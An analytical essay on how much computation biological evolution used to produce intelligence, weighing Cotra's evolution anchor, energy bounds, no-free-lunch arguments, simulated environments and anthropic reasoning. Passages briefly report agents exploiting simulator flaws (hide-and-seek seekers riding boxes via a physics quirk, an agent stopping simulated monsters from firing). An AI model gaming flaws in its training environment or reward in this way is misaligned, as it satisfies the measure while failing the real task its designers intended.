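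1. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year.
2. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules. The budget therefore allows about 10^47 erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two orders of magnitude. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three more.
4. Real systems work far above the theoretical minimum (four or five orders), and most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution (two or three).
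5. This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

The deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, and Erdil uses 11. The full range would give totals from 10^43 to 10^46.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human being. They reasoned that a person gets more computation from each joule than the Earth gets on average from the energy reaching it, because most of that energy isn't used to process information. Their upper bound was 6 × 10^40 FLOP based on the energy consumption of the brain alone, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on that of the whole body. Both are a little below Cotra's estimate.

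These bounds are less certain than they look. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, as Cotra's central estimate implies, gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, a billion years of the Earth's energy would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Lowering this to 6 × 10^40 requires assuming that only about one joule in three million went into computation, or that brains get far fewer FLOP from each joule. The first assumption is quite plausible, since most sunlight only warms the planet, animals get a small part of the energy plants capture, and nervous tissue is a small part of most animals. But it is an ecological estimate, not a physical limit. Estimates of the brain's speed also vary widely, from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s in the range Ahuja and Schmidt cite. They also warn that converting biological energy into FLOP might be fundamentally flawed.

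At 300 kelvin, and with 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, a computer using the Earth's entire energy supply at Landauer's limit for a billion years could have performed between 10^51 and 10^52 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's top figure, 4 × 10^51 FLOP in the most detailed row of the table, falls in that range. Animals did not use the planet's entire energy supply at perfect efficiency, so nearly all of those operations would go into simulating a neuron's chemistry on a computer, and would not be computation that the neuron itself performed.

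"How much computation evolution used" can refer to the information processing that took place in animals, which energy can limit. It can also refer to the computation a computer would need to reproduce it, which may be far greater, because simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

### What the totals leave out

Both neuron counts leave out the evolution of cells before there were nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom excluded deliberately. Much of evolution's search may have gone into the molecules that supply cells with energy, but engineers don't need to reinvent these because computers run on electricity.

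The total would be much larger if it included cells as well as nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar simple cells) alive today. Simulating them at just one FLOP per second each would take about 5 × 10^30 FLOP/s, or 500,000 times Cotra's figure for all nervous systems. Baum argued that some of the earlier evolution of cells matters for AI, because it produced the genetic encoding that later evolution searched with.

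The totals also leave out development, the process by which a genome builds a nervous system. Cotra acknowledges that for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the neurons. Nor do the totals include bodies or surroundings, or correct for planets where evolution failed.

Cotra expected a designed search to need less computation than evolution but still centred the estimate on 10^41, calling this "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions. That may be sensible for a forecast, but it offsets unknown reductions in computation against unknown additions without measuring either.

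### Why a designed search might need less

Natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, and Cotra thinks they were much larger than an efficient search would need. If every population had been a thousand times smaller, the total would fall to 10^38 FLOP. Suppose a useful mutation arises once in a million births. A species with a billion births per generation produces about a thousand copies of it each generation, when a few might be enough. But if the mutation arises once in 10^12 births, that species waits about a thousand generations for it, and a species a thousand times smaller waits about a million.

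Theories of selection's speed do not settle how much a smaller population would slow evolution. Worden's limit on the information gained per generation does not depend on population size, while the limit that Hledík and colleagues proved is proportional to it. In a comment on Erdil's post, the AI researcher John Schulman argued that running many independent computations and selecting one is much less useful than running a single computation for longer. He was discussing searches on separate planets, but his point applies to some extent to animals of the same generation, which cannot build on each other's improvements as their descendants can.

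Reproductive success is also a very noisy measure of how well an animal learns. An animal with a slightly better way of learning may drown in a flood before it breeds. Nearly all slightly helpful mutations die out while still rare, so the same mutation typically has to arise dozens of times before it spreads. A programmer could test two learning algorithms on identical tasks and measure the difference more precisely.

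Much of the selection in nature has nothing to do with intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom mention the ongoing contest between parasites and immune systems. Better brains also need more energy and often take longer to mature, so selection may eliminate them even when they work. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning, so improvements to learning spread slowly among them. This also delays any later improvement that depends on those changes.

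Evolution also wastes computation because it lacks foresight. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it makes little use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. It can get stuck on a local peak, whereas a programmer would change the task or offer a series of gradually harder tests. A programmer can also end a test once the result is clear, instead of simulating every neuron of a failed candidate until it dies.

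These savings are hard to quantify. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that they could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Starting from the corrected low end of their estimates of evolution's computation, 3 × 10^41 FLOP, a saving of 5 orders leaves 3 × 10^36, far beyond any existing computer. A saving of 25 orders leaves 3 × 10^16, which one graphics card running at 10^13 FLOP/s could finish in under an hour. Nobody has evolved a human-level mind with so little computation, so a saving that large is believable only if evolution's computation was near the top of their range.

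The separate savings in computation cannot simply be multiplied. A large population is wasteful, but averages out some of the noise in fitness. If a programmer shrinks the population, chance outweighs small advantages more often, so some of the saved computation has to be used to make the fitness tests less noisy. An artificial test can also select for the wrong thing, which might waste more computation than all the other improvements save. The value of each improvement also depends on the fitness landscape around the learning algorithms, which nobody has mapped.

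Cotra's genome anchor gives some idea of how much computation one particular improvement on evolution might save. It supposes that engineers could use gradients, instead of mutation and selection, to search a space with only as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes (750 million). Each test simulates a life of about five years with a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s, so it takes about 10^24 FLOP. The total is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, nearly eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact architecture, and it was unclear whether gradient methods could search it effectively. The saving therefore depends on solving a hard problem, and should not be subtracted from the evolution anchor in advance.

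### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejects the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2021, mainly because "the resource gets consumed differently". A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

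In the dialogue, a character in about 2006 calculates that evolution used 10^43 operations and concludes that human-level AI is a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that anyone could have seen that this overestimated the computation needed, even without knowing which better method would turn up. Re-running evolution was appealing because it required no idea of how to design a mind. Researchers' knowledge mostly accumulates, so the most efficient known method should need less computation over time, and an estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

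This is a strong objection to using evolution's total as a prediction, but a weaker one to using it as an upper bound. We know of no way to make a mind using twenty watts, whereas 10^41 FLOP is an estimate of the computation used by a process that did make one. Engineers should not need more than that, however differently they work, provided the estimate includes everything essential and brains did not evolve through rare luck. If rare luck was involved, the same computation would usually fail. In the comments on Erdil's post, one person thought that deep learning's success had discredited the evolution anchor, and another answered that the anchor was only meant to limit how much computation one might need.

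Ahuja and Schmidt report another reply, from Carl Shulman and the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who argue that progress in AI software has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have enough computation to run them. If they are right, computation is a better guide to progress than Yudkowsky allows. But that would not show that evolution's total is the relevant amount, since engineers could still need only a tiny fraction of it.

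### Comparison with training runs

The largest training runs have used far less computation than these totals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computation in AI, noted in a 2022 summary of Cotra's study that Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, a figure Ahuja and Schmidt quote. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in about two seconds.

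*What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites figures from Epoch AI that put growth in the computation available for training at about 3.6-fold a year. If the largest runs have grown at that rate since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have reached roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, equivalent to a little over three minutes of evolution. The remaining gap is almost 14 orders of magnitude, which would take about 25 years to close at the same rate.

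The energy required makes growth on that scale very doubtful. Even at the efficiency Cotra's figures imply for a human brain, 10^41 FLOP would take 2 × 10^27 joules, as much as the Earth's whole energy budget for 500 years. A full replay would need computers that run much closer to Landauer's limit than brains do. Otherwise, the search would have to avoid most of evolution's computation.

Engineers have achieved a lot with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, roughly what evolution used in a hundredth of a second. If computation alone determined ability, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra takes this as a reason to think that engineers would need less computation than evolution used.

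That seems right for engineering in general, but it says less about blind search. AlphaStar's designers supplied its learning algorithm, which evolution had to find. Language models have a further advantage, because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. A fairer comparison for much of this training is the learning in a single lifetime. By Cotra's estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of 32, so GPT-4's training took about 20 such lifetimes, while the evolution anchor is 10^17 of them. (Models that learn in context complicate the comparison, because their training also produces a learner.)

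### How Cotra's forecast has held up

Cotra combined the evolution anchor with the other anchors and with projections of future computing power. According to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Alexander concludes in his retrospective that Cotra's central date now looks about twenty years too late. He praises Cotra for foreseeing that progress would come from larger training runs, but thinks the main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had expected an improvement of about 30% a year, based partly on a study of image classifiers. Epoch AI later estimated that methods became about three times as efficient each year. Together with the growth in hardware and spending, this made the effective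 computation for training grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold in Cotra's forecast.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's objection. If efficiency triples every year, the computation needed for a fixed task falls by a factor of more than 700 in six years, so no single number can describe how much computation engineers need. But Alexander also points out that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed.

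The forecast is a poor test of the evolution anchor, which had a weight of only 10%. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one, based on the human brain, would hardly have changed the result. The retrospective even gives Erdil's figure, 10^45 FLOP, as the evolution anchor.

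## What the physical environment contributed

The estimates of evolution's computation include only what happened inside nervous systems. They leave out the environment, which had regularities that a learner could exploit and tested each animal without anyone having to compute the result. A programmer who wants to repeat the search needs a substitute for both the regularities and the tests.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

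A search method picks genomes to test one after another, using the scores it has seen so far. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, asked how such methods compare over all possible problems. Let f be a fitness landscape, a₁ and a₂ any two search methods, m the number of different genomes tested, and C any measure of success that depends only on the scores found, such as the best one. Then:

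Σ_f P(C | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(C | f, m, a₂)

If all possible landscapes are equally likely, all search methods do equally well on average. A method that always moves towards lower scores then finds high ones as often as one that always moves towards higher scores.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are three genomes in a row and each either works or fails, so there are eight possible landscapes. Two searchers may each test two genomes, and both start with the leftmost. If it fails, the "stepper" tests the middle genome next, and the "jumper" tests the one on the right.

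| Landscapes | Number | Stepper finds a working genome | Jumper finds a working genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle genome matches at least one neighbour | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| The middle genome differs from both neighbours | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 8 | 6 | 6 |

A search that jumps away from failed genomes does better where neighbouring genomes tend to have similar fitness, because the neighbours of a failed genome are then more likely to fail too. It loses exactly as much on the other landscapes.

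Wolpert and Macready show that a search method's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to. Mutation and selection alone therefore cannot explain why evolution succeeded. Its success is evidence that the method matched the world it operated in, and the same method might not succeed in a different world.

In *On the Futility of Blind Search*, Joseph Culberson explains the theorem with a scene from the film *UHF*. A blind man on a park bench twists a Rubik's cube at random, holds it up and asks his friend, "Is this it?" The friend says no, and the man twists it again. Culberson's searcher is blind in a stronger sense than evolution, because he knows nothing about how the puzzle works and learns only the score of each attempt.

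Culberson's proof replaces the friend with an adversary who makes up a random score whenever the searcher tries something new. The scores are equally random whatever the searcher picks, so no method of picking can help. Culberson also calculates that if each string of n bits has a different score, any given method can find the best string within k tests, on average, for only about k in every 2^n possible problems. With 100 bits and a billion tests, that is fewer than one problem in 10^21.

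Culberson then asks how evolution got so far with DNA strings billions of letters long. Part of the answer is that the universe is not random in the adversary's sense. It obeys strong natural laws, and conditions on Earth have stayed within fairly narrow limits, perhaps partly by luck. Culberson also suggests that life gradually found ways of recombining DNA that tend to mix useful pieces, so the search became short-sighted instead of blind. This is close to Watson's idea that evolution has learned to produce useful variation. But a search that has adapted to one kind of problem is no longer suited to every kind, so life's evolution is no reason to expect a genetic algorithm to do well on an arbitrary task.

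### Dembski's use of the theorem

By contrast, William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, argued in the 2002 book *No Free Lunch* that if no search beats chance on average, an evolutionary search can succeed only if an intelligent being has supplied a suitable fitness landscape.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, replied that the theorem is correct but irrelevant to biology, where its assumption that all fitness landscapes are equally likely does not hold. Under that assumption, the fitness of each genome is drawn at random, independently of the fitness of similar genomes. A genome with one changed letter would then be no more likely to work than a random string of DNA. But a human baby typically carries several dozen new mutations, and most babies are healthy.

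Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks wrote a response, and the blog The Panda's Thumb (2007) reported Häggström's answer to it under the heading *Häggström: Uniform distribution is a model assumption*. The assumption that all landscapes are equally likely is a strong claim about the world and needs evidence.

The dispute later narrowed. *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), a post on the same blog, quotes a defender of the design argument who accepted that the landscape could be somewhat smoother than chance. The defender doubted that this was enough to account for biology, but added, "I do not have a proof of this."

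That concession gives up the argument from the theorem and leaves an empirical question about how smooth the landscape is. Healthy babies are evidence of smoothness only for small steps around genomes that already work, and such steps need not lead from animals that cannot learn to animals that can. The theorem doesn't settle whether they do. In a later paper, Wolpert and Macready mention that similar results hold even for some sets of problems that are not equally likely. A world therefore has to have regularities that suit the given search.

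### Regularities that make learning cheap

A million-pixel picture with 256 shades of grey can take 256^1,000,000 forms. A table listing which ones show a cat would need far more entries than there are atoms in the universe, but networks with a few million adjustable numbers can recognise cats quite well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that physics is part of the explanation: small networks can compute only a tiny fraction of the mathematically possible functions, the physical world produces only a tiny fraction of the possible data, and the two fractions happen to be very similar.

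The physical world is regular in three ways. First, few quantities interact at once. The equations physicists use for energy usually multiply together only two to four quantities. Second, interactions are local, so things directly affect only what is next to them. Third, the laws of physics have symmetries, such as being the same at every place and time.

Their example is a microphone that measures air pressure n times. Without restrictions, describing how likely each possible sequence of readings is may need infinitely many numbers. If readings interact only in pairs, (n+1)(n+2)/2 numbers are enough, which is 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, this falls to 2n, or 2,000. If the same rule also applies at every moment, three numbers are enough, however long the recording is.

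The world is also built in layers, with atoms in molecules, molecules in cells and cells in animals, and this favours networks with many layers. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs 2^n neurons to multiply n numbers, which is over a million neurons for 20 numbers. A deep network can multiply the 20 numbers two at a time, with about four neurons for each multiplication, so it needs fewer than a hundred. Nearly ten years later, the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still named locality and this kind of layered composition as the two key principles behind deep learning.

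Lin and colleagues acknowledge that simple laws can produce complicated data if an observer sees only some of the variables, or sees them scrambled, as in an encrypted message. Their results also concern how large a network has to be, not how to find the right one. For example, a deep network of fewer than a thousand neurons can compute the parity of 200 proteins, but selection on overall scores cannot find that network in any feasible time.

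*Why and When Can Deep—but Not Shallow—Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), a review of related mathematics, adds that the structure of a problem depends on the question as well as on the data. Asking whether a photograph contains a snake is a different problem from asking whether the same photograph has an odd number of dark pixels. The review therefore makes a more modest claim, that local algorithms are "good enough" for the problems that mattered in evolution. This is plausible but slightly circular, since the problems that mattered to animals were partly the ones their brains could solve, and no animal survives by predicting something that looks like noise to it.

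These regularities clearly help inner learning. Temporal-difference learning, for example, works for a monkey because the juice follows the light reliably and soon. They probably help the outer search too. If one rule can learn about food, predators and places, selection can favor improvements to that rule in each of these situations. Physics makes bodies tolerant of small changes, because a leg that is 1% longer usually works about as well. But nobody has measured whether learning rules are equally tolerant. The fruit fly experiments started from a rule that already worked.

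An engineer can get most of these regularities without extra work by using photographs and recordings, which come from the same physical world. A programmer who invents a world has to build them in.

### Rivals, prey and new niches

An environment full of regularities can still fail to produce learning if even the easiest task that earns a reward is too hard for simple organisms. In Valiant's theory, complex circuits evolve only if the environment rewards a series of targets, each within reach. Other organisms can supply such a series because they improve too.

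Suppose an animal's chance of escaping a predator follows the S-shaped curve that chess organisations use to predict results from ratings. A small gain in skill then helps most when the two are evenly matched. It raises survival about 25 times as much for an animal that escapes half the time as for one that escapes 1% or 99% of the time. Against a predator that never changed, prey would either die out or soon face little selection for further improvement. If the predator improves at a similar rate, the contest stays in the range where small gains matter. For example, bats evolved sonar, many moths evolved ears that can hear it, and some tiger moths now produce clicks that jam it.

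New species also create new ways to live. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, give the example of high branches, an opportunity for giraffes that did not exist before there were trees.

Rivalry does not get around the no-free-lunch theorem, at least in biology. Wolpert and Macready later found an exception for players who train one member of their group as a champion to face an unknown opponent. Once the players have seen every possible reply to one move, they know its worst result. They can then stop exploring any other move as soon as it produces a worse one, and a method that does this beats one that does not, on average over all games. But the theorem still applies to typical biological contests, where nobody trains a champion, and rivals help there because the problems they pose arise in a world with regularities.

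Competitors also don't always pose harder problems. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Aggressive orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak past the orange ones to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out. Each type becomes common in turn, and the cycle repeats. Culberson gives the example of trees. A flat leaf covering the ground would collect sunlight with much less building material, but trees win because they shade flat leaves. An organism only has to beat its neighbours, and Culberson wonders whether evolution is often just "wandering around" in such local contests.

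Experiments in software suggest that competition between agents can keep making a task harder for a while. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the others. Over hundreds of millions of games, the agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. At one stage the hiders built shelters out of boxes, and at another the seekers exploited a quirk of the simulated physics to ride on top of a box and look over the walls. Because the researchers supplied the learning algorithm, the experiment is evidence about what agents can learn from competing with rivals, not about whether rivals help evolution find a learning algorithm.

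### Selection for robustness to the unforeseen

Lehman and colleagues think that other organisms made survival harder and the future unpredictable. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Animals have always faced it, because no species could foresee how the others would evolve. The paper argues that evolution under these conditions selects for robustness to situations that no ancestor has met.

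The argument has four parts. Lineages have to survive for very long periods, which removes fragile ones. Evolution keeps producing different kinds of organisms, each in effect a bet about the future. Each new kind creates unforeseen situations for the others. And mutation can alter any part of the design, including the way an animal learns. The paper's main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and flourished there.

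Successful invaders are a biased sample, however, because people rarely notice the species that arrive and die out. Long survival is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Well over 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct, and a lineage can survive by luck alone. If a thousand lineages each had an even chance of surviving each mass extinction, whatever their traits, about 31 would remain after five, and they would look very robust.

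Some better evidence that learning helps animals cope with a range of unforeseen conditions comes from birds. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 attempts to introduce birds to new regions. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they more readily found new ways to feed. This does not show that selection among lineages produced learning because it helps in unforeseen conditions, since learning also benefits animals within a single lifetime.

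The paper contrasts evolution with the usual practice in machine learning, where developers collect as many situations as they can anticipate, train one system on them and then release it. The system can then fail in situations missing from its training, as happened in the game of Go. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, using an odd strategy that another program had discovered. KataGo had learned from millions of games against itself, so its opponent shared its weaknesses and could not expose them.

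Most evolutionary algorithms would also fail the four conditions, because the whole population soon converges on one solution to one fixed problem. Lehman and colleagues don't conclude that engineers should switch to these algorithms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up their argument and proposes using ordinary optimization for well-defined problems and an open-ended search for novelty to supply new problems.

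Some of their evidence about machines was already weakening when they wrote. They cite ARC, a set of puzzles that are hard to solve by memorisation, as a test that had defeated language models until recently. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. None of o3's predecessors had to survive in an open world. The puzzles are still a narrow kind of novelty, since their designers chose them to be fair, and the problems in an open world aren't chosen that way. But the result makes it harder to argue that only something like natural selection can produce a system that copes with unfamiliar tasks.

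### The price of a simulated world

Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution took place in a physically realistic world that didn't have to be computed, while a programmer has to simulate such a world or do without one.

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP has no term for the environment. Cotra assumed that running the learner takes nearly all the computation in training. This is obviously right for a model that learns from text, pictures or sound. It was less clear for video games, where Cotra thought the game engine used roughly as much computation as the agent. Cotra still expected the assumption to hold, because learners could grow much larger without needing a game that takes more computation to run.

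Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that this is not enough for a replay of evolution. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a program can't compute what they do without also computing what happens around them. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The examples given range from the video game *Minecraft*, which needs a computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, which might need far more than any existing supercomputer has.

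Whether Cotra's assumption holds depends on the size of the learner. The *Minecraft* figure is about a two-thousandth of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra gives for a human brain, so the assumption is safe for a learner of that size. But the figure is 50 million times the 10,000 FLOP/s that Cotra gives for a nematode, and nematodes make up the evolution anchor. Running a separate game for every worm would take almost all of the computation, so worms would have to share games.

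Sempere's other example, a £1.2 billion supercomputer built for weather forecasting, is weaker than it seems. It runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra allows for the world's nematodes. However, weather models divide the air into blocks kilometres across, and simulating the soil around a worm would require much finer detail.

One reader replied to Sempere with a calculation. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, then another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would hardly change the total. The reader divided this amount in several ways:

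| Equal shares of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s | Number of shares | FLOP/s in each |
|---|---|---|
| Square metres of the Earth's surface | 5 × 10^14 | about 10^10 |
| Plots of 10 by 10 metres | 5 × 10^12 | about 10^12 |
| Nematodes | 10^21 | about 4,000 (the reader wrote 10,000) |
| Human-sized animals | 10^10 | 4 × 10^14 |

A plot of 10 by 10 metres gets roughly the computing power of a good graphics card, which can draw detailed scenery and simulate falling objects. A human-sized animal gets as much as several hundred such cards. But there are about two million nematodes for every square metre of the planet, and 4,000 operations a second per worm is very little to simulate everything it touches, smells and eats. The reader estimated that giving each worm a modest graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude, but thought that worms probably did not matter much.

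A rough calculation of the physics gives a similar answer. A nematode is about a millimetre long, so a program might divide the top 10 centimetres of soil into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, or 10^11 cubes per square metre. If each cube needs 100 operations and the program updates it a thousand times a second, a square metre takes 10^16 FLOP/s, a million times its share in the table. Over the whole planet and the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, simulating the environment would take about 5 × 10^46 FLOP, far more than simulating the animals in it.

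Misha Yagudin, a forecaster, gave Sempere a scale for judging such errors. An environment that adds 10% to the computation is within the estimate's precision, one that needs as much computation as the neurons is "concerning", one that needs ten times as much is a mistake, and one that needs 10^10 times as much is a disaster. The soil calculation falls between the last two. Sempere nevertheless recommended only a small change to forecasts of AI, of between 0.1% and 10%, because the evolution anchor had little weight in them. The objection matters much more to someone who treats 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit on what engineers could need, because it is an upper limit only if an environment that takes little computation to simulate is good enough.

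There are good reasons to think that a simulated environment requiring fairly little computation might be enough to evolve intelligence. The program could compute details only where animals are. Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that the best environment for this is the one that imitates nature most closely. A designer who wants abstract reasoning can test for it directly, without rewarding fast reflexes or sharp eyes. Simulating every particle would be infeasible, but Shulman and Bostrom see little reason to think it would be necessary.

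Even so, two practical difficulties remain. Animals, water and air move between plots, so the computers simulating different plots have to keep exchanging data. Better learning algorithms also don't reduce the compute needed to simulate physics, so the environment could take up a larger share of the total as the learner needs less.

Using robots would avoid the need to simulate physics, since a robot gets its physics from the world as an animal does. But robot tests can't run faster than real time. A million robots that each took an hour per test could do about nine billion tests a year, while 10^21 nematodes complete their lives in weeks.

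### Text, games and learned worlds

Most recent progress in AI has come from avoiding the physical world. Text takes almost no effort to supply, and it reflects many of the world's regularities because people write about the world. Lin and colleagues expect drawings, text and music to resemble the natural data that inspired them far more than they resemble random functions. Lehman and colleagues concede that training on very broad data captures a large range of useful behaviour, and call this an "incredible" discovery. This training did not require simulating a physical environment, such as soil or weather.

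A collection of text is limited as an environment because it does not respond to what a learner does. An animal can turn over a stone to find out what is under it, but a model learning from text depends on somebody having already turned over a similar stone and written down the result. Developers partly get around this by letting models run programs or play games, which respond and are still inexpensive.

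*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that ordinary games are a poor stand-in for the real world because their rules never change, and a program that has learned Go isn't expected to play backgammon. The paper attributes the slow progress of robots and self-driving cars to a world that keeps changing in ways nobody listed in advance. That evidence is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although their makers needed years of driving on real roads as well as simulation.

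A third option is to train a neural network, called a world model, to imitate the world from recordings, and then train an agent inside the imitation. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer 4 in a model of *Minecraft* learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent sometimes mined diamonds in the real game, which takes a long series of steps, without having practised there. In the same year Meta trained its V-JEPA 2 model on more than a million hours of video. After further training on only 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, it could guide arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere.

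Such models can take a lot of compute to run. Dreamer 4's imitation of *Minecraft* runs in real time on a graphics card that can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, some 2,000 times Sempere's figure for the game itself. Learned world models are useful mainly where nobody has written a good simulator.

They also have trouble with the features of nature that may have mattered most. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a user can explore, but when it was announced in August 2025, those worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes. The company listed accurate interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. A simulated world with those limits could teach an agent to walk around a room, but it could hardly sustain a contest between predators and prey over thousands of generations.

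Selection would also exploit the imitation's mistakes. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned version of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, but it didn't work in the real game. Making the imitation less predictable largely solved the problem there. An evolutionary search tries a vast number of variants and keeps whatever scores well, so it would be much more likely to find and exploit such flaws. The physical world has no flaws of this kind because it isn't an imitation.

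Recorded games and videos, like text, contain much that evolved brains had already worked out. This is no drawback for an engineer who only wants a capable machine. But a search that depends on them does not replicate evolution, so its success would not show that 10^41 FLOP is enough to find a learning algorithm in a world without people.

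## What observers can infer from their own evolution

All the estimates of evolution's computation cover a single planet, where the search succeeded. A fair count would also include the planets with life where it failed. If human-level intelligence appears on one in ten planets with life, Cotra's estimate rises from 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP. If it appears on one in 10^1000, the estimate rises to 10^1041. We can't determine which figure is right by looking at our own planet, because everyone who asks lives on a planet where intelligence appeared. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) compares selection effects to a telephone poll, which cannot reveal the opinions of people without telephones.

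Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about what observers can infer from their own evolution. One leaves the question almost as open as before, while the other nearly settles it.

### Ten rooms or a thousand

Shulman and Bostrom introduce the rules with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and your room number is 10 or lower. What probability should you give to heads?

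Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in some reference class, here everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since you would be in some room either way. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, so you were certain to see such a number. After tails, the chance was 10 in 1000, or 1/100. Therefore:

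P(heads | rooms 1–10) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. People normally combine it with SSA, and "SIA" here means the two together. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number the probability of heads is 1/101. Seeing the number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100, as it did under SSA, which returns the probability of heads to 1/2.

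SSA's answer depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the class contains only people in the first ten rooms, you were certain to be in one of those rooms whichever way the coin fell, and SSA leaves heads at 1/2. According to the review of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, identifying the right class is the key problem in applying SSA, particularly when the hypotheses differ in how many observers there are. SIA avoids this problem because widening the class doesn't change a hypothesis's weight. The extra observers raise the weight, but people in your situation make up a smaller share of the class, which lowers it by the same factor.

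### Easy and hard evolution

Suppose human-level intelligence evolves on either one in ten planets with life ("easy") or one in 10^1000 ("hard"), and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that we evolved therefore doesn't by itself change the odds.

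Any inference from our own evolution assumes that somebody exists to make it. If each of N planets with life has a chance q of producing intelligence, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that our existence shows only that at least one planet did, so it counts only against hypotheses on which observers would probably never have arisen anywhere.

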